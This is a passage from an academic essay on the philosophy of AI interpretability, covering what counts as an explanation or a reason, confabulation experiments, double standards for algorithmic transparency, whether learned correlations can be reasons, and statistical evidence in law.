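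The term's history helps explain the confusion. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced it in 2020 to distinguish his work on circuits in image networks from saliency maps, which were attracting growing criticism. His approach was new to computer vision, but when his community turned to language models in 2021, other researchers had already spent about five years relating the behaviour of such models to their internal components. The newcomers mostly did not engage with this earlier work, and the two communities developed in parallel. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many in the older community have since adopted the label, partly because of the money and attention it attracts.

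In the narrow cultural sense, "mechanistic" describes who wrote a paper rather than what they did, so two teams could run the same experiment and only one would be doing mechanistic interpretability. This ambiguity can mislead readers, because anyone who assumes the narrow technical sense will expect causal evidence that a paper may not contain.

The word "feature" causes a similar problem within the field. Williams and colleagues note that researchers use it both for something inside a network, such as a pattern of activity, and for what that pattern represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. This distinction separates the question of what a model represents from the question of which parts of it do the representing. It removes the ambiguity without requiring a definition of interpretability.

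### Whether networks are already explainable

Philosophers of science have been developing theories of explanation since the 1940s, and some think machine-learning researchers have been reinventing them badly. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that four standard accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks as they do to anything else. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), replies that none of the four does.

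Erasmus and his co-authors use the example of a network that classifies breast density in mammograms. It agreed with expert radiologists on 77% of test cases when choosing among four categories. The table shows how they apply each account to the network and how Páez responds.

| Account | How it explains an event | Applied to the network | Páez's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Deduces it from a law and the facts of the case | Deduce the classification from the network's weights and structure and the values of the image | A list of particular weights is not a general law |
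| Inductive-statistical | Shows that statistical laws and the facts made it probable | Infer the network's accuracy from how it was trained and on what data | This leaves individual classifications unexplained |
| Causal-mechanical | Traces the causal processes that led to it | Follow the signals from node to node | The signals are numbers in a calculation, so talk of causes is only an analogy |
| New mechanist | Describes the parts and activities that regularly produce it | Describe how nodes and layers turn an image into a classification | A calculation is not a genuine mechanism |

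Erasmus and colleagues argue that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. A deduction with 11 million premises is still a deduction. Complexity can make an explanation impossible to understand, though, so the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is really between accuracy and understanding. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The loan formula and the refused applicant's figures already explain the refusal. Someone who tells the applicant that the late payment made the difference is interpreting that explanation.

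Páez thinks this position is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, since something always did, and false if the claim is that people can always give a true description of what produced the output.

One of his reasons for the second claim is weak. He says nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. But the weights are stored in a file, so a developer can read them without inferring them from the data. The objection applies only to outsiders, such as a defendant facing a secret commercial score.

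Páez's point about laws is better. Carl Hempel, who helped to develop the deductive-nomological account, required laws to be general and denied that a summary of particular facts could be one. A network's weights do look like particular facts. But the function they define gives an output for endlessly many possible inputs, and Páez says elsewhere in the chapter that this makes models "akin to a law of nature". It is hard to see why a function too general to count as a single event would not be general enough to count as a law.

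Philosophers also disagree with Páez about mechanisms. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, urge AI researchers to use the strategies life scientists use to discover how an organism's parts work together. Researchers can already change a network's internal activity and see the output change, and biologists often find mechanisms in the same way. Páez could answer that such experiments show only how the calculation depends on its parts. The dispute would then be mostly about which dependencies should be called causal.

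Páez wants to replace the goal of "explainable AI" with understandable AI. He doubts anyone will find a formal definition of explanation, and he measures understanding by what a person can do with it. Someone who understands a model can correctly say what would have happened if the input had been different, and can perhaps fix the model, profit from it or game it. The refused applicant would show understanding by working out which changes would get them the loan.

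Both sides think that complex networks are difficult to understand and that methods should address this, so they agree on more than their titles suggest. Interpretability depends on the audience in both proposals, but Páez's version is easier to test because researchers can measure whether someone answers what-if questions correctly, as they already do in some of the simulation experiments.

### One definition or many

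Lipton's remedy requires only a definition that is good enough for the claim at hand. Räz's *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024) offers a way to organise such definitions by what a researcher wants to explain and what they use to explain it. Using the applicant's late payment to explain a refusal would then be one kind of interpretability, and using the past borrowers in the training data would be another.

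Barbiero and colleagues think this kind of pluralism is inadequate. They call the whole field ill-posed and offer their four symmetries as a mathematical definition. The machine-learning researcher Kevin Murphy, whose probabilistic approach they follow, expects nobody to find a universal mathematical definition.

Local definitions are enough to answer Lipton's charge. If a lender calls a model interpretable, meaning that its loan officers can predict the model's output, and shows that they can, the claim is scientific even if hospitals use the word differently. A universal definition would also allow comparisons between models across purposes, but it isn't clear how much anyone needs these. A lender choosing a model wants to know whether it suits loan officers and has little use for its rank among medical models.

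### The state of the field in 2026

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 explainability papers, which provides something close to the count that Lipton's argument lacked. They found that 77% of the papers proposed new methods and only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. About 20% emphasised theory, but the theory usually concerned side issues.

These percentages are rough. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers about the papers and agreed with 88% of them. An error rate of around 12% could noticeably distort a figure as small as 11%. A paper can also state its aim clearly without a formal definition, so the survey doesn't show that the other 89% made untestable claims.

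The charge is that definitions are missing at three levels. Researchers don't agree on what counts as an explanation. They also don't agree on how to define particular types of explanation, such as feature attributions and the "concepts" that some methods extract from networks. Finally, many methods have settings with no clear meaning. For example, nothing specifies what aspect of an explanation LIME's distance setting is meant to control.

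Practice is just as fragmented. The 34 researchers and practitioners in their other survey named 40 methods from six classes of explanation. Feature attribution alone accounted for 24 mentions of 16 methods. Eight people said they hadn't known which method to choose, and 15 said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation. Eighteen had picked a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, while only ten cited rigorous research behind it.

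Having many methods is not a problem in itself, because they may answer different questions, and Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that some of the variety may be legitimate. Twenty-six of the 34 also said that explanations had helped them at least moderately. But people who can't check a method's quality can't easily tell whether it is as helpful as they think.

The researchers say explainability lacks the clear measure of progress that deep learning had all along, since anyone could see predictions becoming more accurate. This is their reply to the argument that definitions will come later, as much of the theory of deep learning did. They do not insist on mathematics, but they say a paper should specify what it explains and to whom. They cite counterfactual explanation as a type that already has a clear objective.

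### The comparison with fairness

Fairness was once in a similar position, and researchers responded by writing several precise definitions, which conflict. Suppose that 80 out of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 50 out of 100 in another. In both groups, a model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default. It meets a definition of fairness that requires equal error rates. But it approves 76 people in the first group and only 55 in the second, so it fails a definition that requires equal approval rates. It also fails a third definition, which requires approved applicants in both groups to be equally likely to repay, because about 95% of those approved in the first group would repay, compared with 82% in the second. If the groups repay at different rates, no lender that approves anyone can satisfy all three definitions.

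Nobody has unified these definitions, but people can now test whether a model is fair by a given definition and prove which definitions are incompatible. Interpretability could also benefit from precise definitions, even without settling on a single one. But precision did not settle which kind of fairness a lender should choose. It also caused confusion, according to Lipton and Steinhardt, because researchers named simple equations after complex legal doctrines and so misled policymakers about how easily developers could build ethical aims into a model.

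The comparison also has a limit. Anyone with a model's decisions, the true outcomes and each person's group can calculate whether the model meets these definitions of fairness. A computer can check some definitions of interpretability, such as a limit on the number of features, but those definitions leave out the person who is supposed to understand the model. To test a model against the other definitions, researchers have to recruit people like its intended users and find out what they can do with it.

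## What a reason is, and how well people report their own

Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because she dislikes him. On the form, she writes that he owes £20,000 on credit cards. The debt is real, and a careful officer could have refused him because of it. But this officer has approved other people with similar debts, and she would have approved him if she had liked him. The debt is a reason in the sense that it could justify the refusal, but not in the sense that it explains why she refused him. These two senses have to be separated before asking whether a model gives reasons.

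### Reasons that favour, motivate or merely explain

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or action. The applicant's debt is a normative reason to refuse him, whatever the officer was thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, and one such reason can outweigh another. For example, the fact that the applicant has a wealthy guarantor might outweigh his debt, but if nothing does, the debt justifies the refusal.

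A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone actually based a belief or action. In the encyclopedia's example, a finance minister taxes sugary drinks because the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will also reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it but not her reason. Similarly, the debt justifies what the loan officer did, but it wasn't why she did it.

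Her dislike moved her, but she may not have weighed it at all. It is a merely explanatory reason, which explains an action without favouring it or guiding the person who acts. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* makes the same point about Othello. His jealousy explains why he kills Desdemona, but the consideration he acts on is that she has been unfaithful. She has been faithful, so a motivating reason can also be false.

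A reason explanation cites the decision-maker's motivating reasons. "The officer refused him because she disliked him" is a true explanation of the refusal, but it is a reason explanation only if she treated her dislike as a ground for refusing.

Reasons for belief differ from reasons for action. Late payments are a reason to believe an applicant will default, because they are evidence of it. Whether to refuse the loan also depends on how much a default would cost. A bonus for every approved loan might tempt an officer to approve, but it isn't evidence that borrowers will repay.

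The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew a related contrast with the sentence "I am going to fail this exam". Someone making a prediction will support it with evidence, such as not having studied, while someone announcing a plan will explain what they hope to gain by failing. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* points out that she did not think this contrast was enough to define intention. The contrast still applies to lending, where the model's prediction is separate from the lender's decision rule.

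### Three accounts of giving a reason

In 1963 Donald Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action. In his account, a reason consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief that the action will serve it. A loan officer who wants to avoid losses and believes that an applicant will default has a reason to refuse the loan. But people can have a reason to do something and still do it for a different reason. Someone might vacuum early in the morning knowing both that they will have no time later and that the noise will annoy a rude neighbour, but do it for only one of these reasons. According to Davidson, only that reason caused the action.

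A belief can cause an action without being the reason for it. Suppose the thought of the applicant's debt makes an officer so nervous that her finger slips and hits the "refuse" button. Her belief about the debt caused the refusal, but she didn't refuse for that reason. Davidson accepted that a reason has to cause the action in the right way, but he doubted that anyone could say exactly what that way is.

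Anscombe (1957) argues in *Intention* that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. O'Brien's *Actions and questions* quotes her description of that sense as one "in which the answer, if positive, gives a reason for acting". Some answers give only a cause, such as "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled". An officer who says "Did I? I meant to approve him" rejects the question altogether. Richter's *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)* explains that, for Anscombe, an intention is an aspect of the act and not an earlier event that causes it.

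This fits the way people talk about their actions, but it makes the loan officer harder to criticise. If she has deceived herself and sincerely answers "because of his debts", she has given the right type of answer. Davidson can say directly that her answer is wrong because the debts did not cause the refusal.

People use "because" both to give reasons and to report causes, which hides the difference between them. Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, compares two things Mary might say. "I go to London because John is there" gives her reason. "I go to London because my XYZ-neurons have fired" reports a cause, which she might have learned about in a lecture. Freitag argues that in the first sentence Mary is expressing a belief on which she bases her intention, rather than proposing a theory about what explains her behaviour. He concludes that motivating reasons are beliefs, as Davidson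 thought, although most philosophers now think they are the things believed. On either view, Mary has to believe that John is in London for his being there to be her reason for going.

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom focused on the commitments people take on when they give a reason. In 1956 Sellars wrote that to describe someone as knowing something is to place them in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Brandom developed this into an account of assertion, in which someone who makes a claim commits themselves to whatever follows from it, and others may ask what entitles them to it. In his view, a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red makes no claim, because it cannot infer from the sentence that the thing is coloured, or withdraw it when someone points out that the lighting is red.

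A loan officer who tells an applicant "your debts are too high" commits herself to the view that such debts count against a borrower, and to treating the next person with the same debts in the same way unless there is some relevant difference. If the applicant replies that she approved his neighbour, who owes more, she has to find a difference, change her mind or admit that the debts weren't the reason. This account explains why giving a reason matters to the person who receives it. But a quick-witted officer could defend her stated reason against every challenge even if she had actually turned the applicant down because she disliked him.

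### Four tests

These accounts pick out different things that people want from a reason, and each suggests a question to ask about a consideration that someone offers as the reason for an output or decision:

1. Does the consideration favour the output?
2. Did it produce the output?
3. Did the decider take it as favouring the output?
4. Can the decider answer a challenge to it?

The test of favouring comes from the idea of a normative reason, and the test of production comes from Davidson. Anscombe's question is about what made the action seem worth doing to the decider, and the last test comes from Sellars and Brandom. The table applies these tests to four refusals by a loan officer.

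| What happened | Consideration | Favours refusal | Produced refusal | Taken as favouring it | Officer can answer a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She acted on a real debt | The debt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She acted on dislike and cited a real debt | The debt | Yes | No | Yes | Usually |
| She acted on a debt recorded by mistake | The supposed debt | No | Yes, through her belief | Yes | Until someone corrects the record |
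| She was harsher because she was tired | Her tiredness | No | Yes | No | No |

The officer who acted on dislike fails only the test of production. She knows debt is a good ground for refusal and can argue for it. An applicant who hears her explanation has almost no way to tell her apart from the honest officer in the first row.

A motivating reason has to pass two tests. It must have produced the output, and the person must have taken it to favour the output. It must also have produced the output because the person took it that way. The officer whose finger slipped believed there was a debt, and that belief caused the refusal. She also thought the debt counted in favour of refusing, but that thought did not cause the refusal, so the debt was not her motivating reason. Later sections apply these tests to explanation methods and language models.

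### Experiments on what people say about their choices

People often sincerely give reasons that did not produce their judgements. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In its best-known experiment, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied it.

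In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named products. Those who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across several such pairs, memorising the words raised the share who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students rarely mentioned the words when explaining their answers, and said, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand.

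Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who explain their own behaviour often rely on common beliefs about what usually causes it, as an observer would. A study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, also from 1977, is closer to the loan officer's job. Students read a job applicant's file and judged her character, while the researchers varied details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at an interview. The students' reports of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file. For most of the judgements, neither the reports nor the guesses corresponded much to the real influences, but the students were fairly accurate about what had influenced their judgements of her intelligence.

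In a 2005 choice blindness experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of these trials. Including those who later said they had suspected something raises the figure to at most 26%. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

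### What the experiments leave open

In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected to Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion, pointing out that many of the experiments compared groups of people who had been treated differently. The researchers were asking participants about a comparison that only the researchers could make, because each participant saw only one version and could not know what they would have done in the other.

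A 2014 review by Ben Newell and David Shanks offers a simpler explanation of the stocking choices. Shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right and preferred the latest one unless it seemed worse. Position would then have affected the choice only by determining which pair they saw last. A shopper who said "this pair seemed the best" might have been reporting her motivating reason correctly, even though the pair was no better than the others. She would then be like Othello, who was wrong about Desdemona but not about why he acted. The pair's position, which she failed to report, would be a merely explanatory reason.

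The choice blindness effect has held up better. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found it again when they swapped jams and teas that 180 supermarket customers had just tasted or smelled. The customers detected no more than a third of the swaps. When the researchers reversed people's survey answers on moral questions, 69% of respondents accepted at least one of two reversed answers.

But people can do better with help. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces. For some choices, an expert interviewer first guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps.

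What the trick shows about ordinary reasons is less clear. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, observes that participants in these studies explained a choice that someone had falsely attributed to them, never the one they had really made. The experiments therefore show that people can sincerely invent a reason without noticing, but not how often they do so when nobody has deceived them. They also mostly involve quick choices with little at stake. A loan officer who follows written guidelines might report her reasons much more accurately, or the guidelines might just give her more respectable reasons to cite.

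### The argument that people are opaque too

Findings like these have led some philosophers to defend black boxes. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge's reasons for a sentence don't reveal the mental process that set the weight of each factor. Judges sometimes decide what outcome would be fair and only then look for a precedent to support it. The paper also quotes a researcher's claim that human credit checkers are more likely to lend to a well-dressed applicant than to a dishevelled one.

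Zerilli and colleagues base their proposal on Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance explains it by physics and chemistry, the design stance by how the parts work together, and the intentional stance by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her beliefs and desires explain this well enough, and a description of her neurons would be useless to her friends. Zerilli and colleagues argue that since society accepts intentional explanations from officials, it should accept similar ones for algorithms, such as feature attributions and counterfactual explanations.

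They allow that the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine is deciding, and that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) give some support to the psychological part of the diagnosis. They suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

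Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the main argument as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are. The second is that, if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the second premise because AI and people might be equally opaque overall but in different ways, and the concern may be about the unfamiliar way in which AI is opaque. People have long experience of how loan officers go wrong, including through dislike of an applicant, and have created complaints procedures and discrimination laws in response.

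The argument also conflates different tests. Evidence of confabulation shows that people can fail the test of production, but not that they fail the test of taking a consideration as favouring what they do, or that they can't answer a challenge. The officer who acted on dislike passes both of these latter tests, so even if she is as opaque as a neural network, it doesn't follow that the network gives reasons as well as she does.

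### The case for a double standard

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend higher standards for algorithms. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor gave the wrong angle for the aircraft, and an automatic system responded by pushing the nose down. An intentional explanation would be that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply. That explanation is no use to anyone who wants to prevent another crash, because they need to know that the system was designed to rely on a single sensor.

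Design explanations would help with human decisions too, but nobody can yet provide them for most of those decisions or change how a judge's brain works. Engineers can inspect and change an algorithm, and they are responsible for how they build it. Zerilli and colleagues agree that decisions should be as transparent as they can be made without unreasonable burden. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that if algorithms can be made more transparent than human decisions, people should demand more transparency from them.

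This is convincing for systems like Boeing's, whose rules were written by engineers. It is less convincing for a large neural network, because its developers can read every weight and still not know which part of the design to fix. The extra transparency may therefore not be feasible where critics most want it.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some networks have no intentional explanation. A network that recognises dogs might rely on a complicated arithmetical combination of pixel values that corresponds to no belief anyone could state. Dennett allows people to attribute beliefs to a system only if doing so helps predict its behaviour. But an accurate network is easy to predict in most cases, since it usually answers "dog" when there is a dog. The attribution fails when the network makes strange mistakes, which is when people most want an explanation.

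### Whether people live up to the reasons they give

Peters accepts for the sake of argument that people often don't know what caused their decisions, but objects that the comparison leaves out the effect of stating a reason. People tend to regulate their later thought and conduct to fit the reasons they give, which philosophers call mindshaping. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience has told others what to expect from her, and they will criticise her if she then hires someone with even less. She therefore has a motive to make experience count in later decisions, even if it played no part in the first.

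Explanation systems usually do not affect the model they explain. In Peters's example, a model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but a separate system attributes the prediction to age. The explanation will stay wrong until a developer corrects it. A person who gave the same false explanation might start to base her decisions on age.

He adds that opaque human judgement can have a respectable origin. Doctors learn explicit rules, practise them until they become habits, and eventually forget some of the reasons. Their intuitions may still follow those reasons, although he concedes that people absorb prejudices in the same way. Peters attributes to Maclure the related reply that institutions such as courts make human decisions more transparent than individual psychology would suggest, because other people check those decisions.

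Peters supports his claim about self-regulation with three kinds of evidence. One comes from later choice blindness studies, in which participants saw the same faces again and tended to choose the one they had been tricked into defending. These studies show that a false belief about a past choice can affect later choices, but they don't isolate the effect of giving a reason, because people might stick with what they think they chose even without giving one.

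A study of political attitudes by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues provides better evidence. They secretly reversed some of their participants' answers, then asked one group only to confirm the answers and another group to argue for them as well. Attitudes shifted in both groups and were still different a week later, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. The researchers found this with 140 people and again with 232. So giving reasons does seem to make people more likely to keep a position. But the study measured only whether people kept the position, and Peters's argument requires that they keep applying the reason. Someone who defends a tax by saying it helps the poor may keep supporting the tax without caring any more about the poor when judging the next policy.

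The third kind of evidence is indirect. People criticise those who act against their stated reasons. Such criticism is fairly rare, and Peters infers that most people act consistently with the reasons they give. The criticism shows that people expect consistency, but its rarity is weak evidence that they get it, because a critic has to see several decisions by the same person to notice an inconsistency. The applicant whom the loan officer disliked sees only his own refusal. She could cite debt to him and a short employment history to the next applicant she dislikes, and neither would know that her reasons had changed.

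Peters claims only that human explanations are sometimes more transparent than those of AI systems. He admits that weakness of will and other factors interfere with self-regulation, and he knows of no study that has compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. He also limits the comparison to black-box systems. The loan model with three features needs no self-regulation, since a late payment will lower the next applicant's score by the same 0.8.

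Even where self-regulation works, it comes too late for the person who received the false explanation, though it could still protect later applicants. A lender could test this by requiring a randomly chosen half of its loan officers to tell each refused applicant the reason, then checking whether the factors those officers cite start to carry more weight in their later decisions.

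## Whether a learned correlation can be a reason

The 2018 magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* contains a short argument that classifiers have no reasons to give. Lipton writes that machine-learning systems "do not know why a given input should receive some label", and know only that certain inputs are correlated with it. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Training rewards a model only for associating inputs with labels.
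2. So the model contains only associations.
3. An association does not say why a label is right.
4. So the model has no reason to give for its output.

The first premise is true of ordinary supervised training, but the other two are harder to defend. (Lipton also wrote that the predictive models of the day could not reason at all, a claim that language models have since put in doubt.)

### Orange basketballs and asthmatic patients

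Lipton imagines a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. Suppose it has 100 training images, 30 of orange basketballs and 70 of other things, none of them orange and none of them a ball with seams. A classifier could learn that orange things are basketballs, or that balls with seams are. Both rules get all 100 images right, so the loss gives training no grounds for preferring either, and a test set from the same source would not separate them. They come apart on 40 new images from elsewhere:

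| New images | Right answers from "orange" | Right answers from "ball with seams" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 orange basketballs | 10 | 10 |
| 10 grey basketballs | 0 | 10 |
| 10 pumpkins | 0 | 10 |
| 10 other objects that are not orange | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 20 (50%) | 40 (100%) |

The first rule fails because colour has little to do with being a basketball. But the rule about seams is also an association, and a model could learn it from the same labels. The example therefore shows that a model can learn a bad association and still score highly, not that every association is bad.

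The pneumonia records pose a harder problem because they lack the information needed to learn a better rule. Suppose that 10% of patients without asthma die, and that asthmatics die in 5% of cases with intensive care and 20% without it. If hospitals always give asthmatics intensive care, a model trained on their records will put an asthmatic's risk at 5%. That is correct for asthmatics who get intensive care, but a doctor deciding whether to send one home needs the 20% figure, which the model cannot learn from these records.

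Caruana and colleagues found that, like asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk predicted by their newer model, and suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded result for one blood test, probably because doctors rarely order it for people who look healthy. The model had partly learned how doctors behave. Researchers can't usually fix this by collecting better data, because withholding care from patients at random would be unethical.

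### Whether a model can learn causes by performing well

The second premise infers what the model contains from what training rewards, and that inference is unreliable. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) discusses a 2022 experiment by Li and others on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The training rewarded only correct predictions, but the model developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training.

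Richens and Everitt also proved a theorem that bears directly on the premise. An agent that adapts well to enough distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. By a causal model they mean a diagram of which variables directly affect which, together with probabilities that allow someone to calculate what would happen if a variable were changed from outside. The theorem has several conditions:

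- The agent must perform close to the best possible level after every "local" shift. Such a shift forces a variable to take some value, or changes its values by a fixed rule, or mixes several such changes at random. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain.
- Its decision must not affect the outcome by changing the environment. Pure prediction tasks satisfy this condition.
- The best decision must depend on what the environment is like.
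- The environment must not be one of a few finely tuned exceptions in which a variable's effects never show up in the agent's average results.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent predicts whether asthmatic patients will die, and scores a point for each correct answer. Researchers tell it that intensive care has closed and that, with probability q, an accident will kill the patient regardless. If the risk of death without intensive care is r, the total risk is q + (1 − q)r, and the agent should switch its answer from "survives" to "dies" when the total passes one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then r must be 0.2. If the researchers repeat the test with intensive care open and the agent switches at about 0.47, the risk is 0.05. The agent's answers alone have shown them that intensive care cuts the risk from 20% to 5%. Richens and Everitt extend this method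 to every variable that influences the agent's score. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly wrong and may miss weak causal links.

An ordinary classifier fails the first condition. Developers train and test it on one distribution, and it usually has no input that could indicate what has changed. The pneumonia model would still predict a 5% risk for asthmatics after the hospital closed its intensive care unit.

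Often the training data could not support anything better than a correlation. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 have both insomnia and depression, 40 have neither, 10 have only insomnia and 10 have only depression. A classifier can learn from this that 80% of people with insomnia are depressed, compared with 20% of people without it. If insomnia causes depression and nothing else links them, curing everyone's insomnia would cut the rate of depression from 50% to 20%. If depression causes insomnia, the rate would stay at 50%. The records are identical in both cases, so a classifier trained only on them would have no basis for adapting to the change. Richens and Everitt point out that many attempts to make models work under new conditions contain a hidden problem of this kind.

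The theorem therefore shows that the second premise does not hold for every system that learns from its score, but the premise remains plausible for the classifiers Lipton had in mind. A model that handles only some shifts might contain part of a causal model. The classifier that learned about seams, for example, can handle a change of colour, but it is far from handling every change.

A sequel, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that pursue many different goals in an unchanging environment. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, and the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. From the agent's choices, one can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For a perfect agent and a probability of one half,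 the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle sequences of 51 steps, and at most 0.05 if it can handle 201. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method also worked fairly well on agents that failed completely at some goals.

The same paper proves that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities. A classifier is much more like this agent than like the long-term planner, because it gives only one answer per case. Even the planner may not know which of two variables at the same moment causes the other, so it needs less causal knowledge than the agent in the 2024 theorem.

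Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the 2024 result to agents whose actions change their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

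These theorems concern behaviour. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that even if a causal model can be reconstructed from an agent's choices, this does not show that the agent uses such a model internally. It also finds it unnatural to assume that the agent learns about each shift directly, since real agents have to infer shifts from their observations. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model, or what the agent can be said to know. So even a system that met all the theorems' conditions might not treat a cause as a reason for its answer.

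### A falling barometer

The third premise is true if it means that a correlation does not identify what makes a label correct. But the conclusion follows only if nothing except what makes a label correct can be a reason, and that is false for beliefs. Someone who sees a barometer's needle fall has a good reason to expect a storm, even though the fall doesn't cause one. The fall is evidence of a storm because the drop in air pressure that moves the needle also tends to precede bad weather.

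How much a correlation can explain depends on the kind of label. Some features are part of what the label describes. Having a cat's body is a large part of being a cat, so pointing out the whiskers, the paws and the shape of the head partly explains why "cat" is right. Seams play a similar role for basketballs.

Other features only indicate the label. A rash can be strong evidence of measles, but a virus causes both the disease and the rash. The correlation gives a doctor a reason to believe the diagnosis, even though the rash isn't what makes it true.

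A loan default is different again because it hasn't happened yet, so the features can only forecast it. Some features may be causes, as when heavy debts leave a borrower no money for repayments. Others may be signs of something else, as when a late payment reflects an unstable job. Unlike the patient with measles, the borrower can still influence the outcome.

The loan model's correlation between late payments and default therefore passes the test of favouring, at least for the belief that an applicant will default. It also passes the test of production, since the formula subtracts 0.8 for each late payment. However, the formula doesn't treat late payments as evidence, and it can't answer a challenge. The lender can treat the correlation as a reason, and it may then be the lender's motivating reason for refusing someone. The model thus gives its users a reason for belief but has no motivating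 reason of its own, which is a weaker conclusion than Lipton's.

The third premise is still right in one important way, because people who don't know why a correlation holds will struggle to tell when it has stopped being evidence. A barometer falls before a storm, but it also falls when someone carries it up a mountain, where the air is thinner. A forecaster who knows why barometers work will ignore the fall on the mountain, but a classifier trained only on readings from sea level will predict a storm. Asthma was a good reason to expect a patient to survive as long as the hospital kept giving asthmatics intensive care, so it was never a reason to send them home.

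### The gatecrasher

Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but the organisers sold only 100 tickets and kept no record of who bought them. The organisers sue John, one of the spectators, for getting in without paying. There is a 90% chance that he did, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more probable than not. Most people still think that John should win. If the evidence were good enough against him, it would be good enough against all 1,000 spectators, including the 100 who paid.

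Philosophers call this the gatecrasher paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* treats such puzzles as a key challenge to modeling legal proof with probability theory. Raising the probability alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, compares two cases about a prisoner called Hank. In the first, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard killed a guard, and the only evidence against Hank is that he was there. In the second, a witness who is right 95% of the time saw him take part. People tend to accept a conviction in the second case but not in the first, although guilt is more probable in the first.

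The table gives five proposed explanations and the main difficulty with each. It draws on Holm, on Ross's *Recent work on the proof paradox* and, for the causal account, on Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*.

| Account | What good evidence against John would do | Why the ticket count fails | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Have a suitable causal link to what he did | His getting in without paying did not produce it | Seems to rule out wrongful convictions that are nobody's fault |
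| Sensitivity | Be missing if he had paid | It would be almost the same if he had paid | Same as for the causal account |
| Safety | Leave no easy way for the verdict to be wrong | He could easily be one of the 100 who paid | On the usual version, no false verdict is ever safe, however good the evidence |
| Normic support | Make his innocence call for a special explanation | Some spectators paid, so it would be no surprise if he had | Seems to exclude DNA matches, and perhaps fingerprints |
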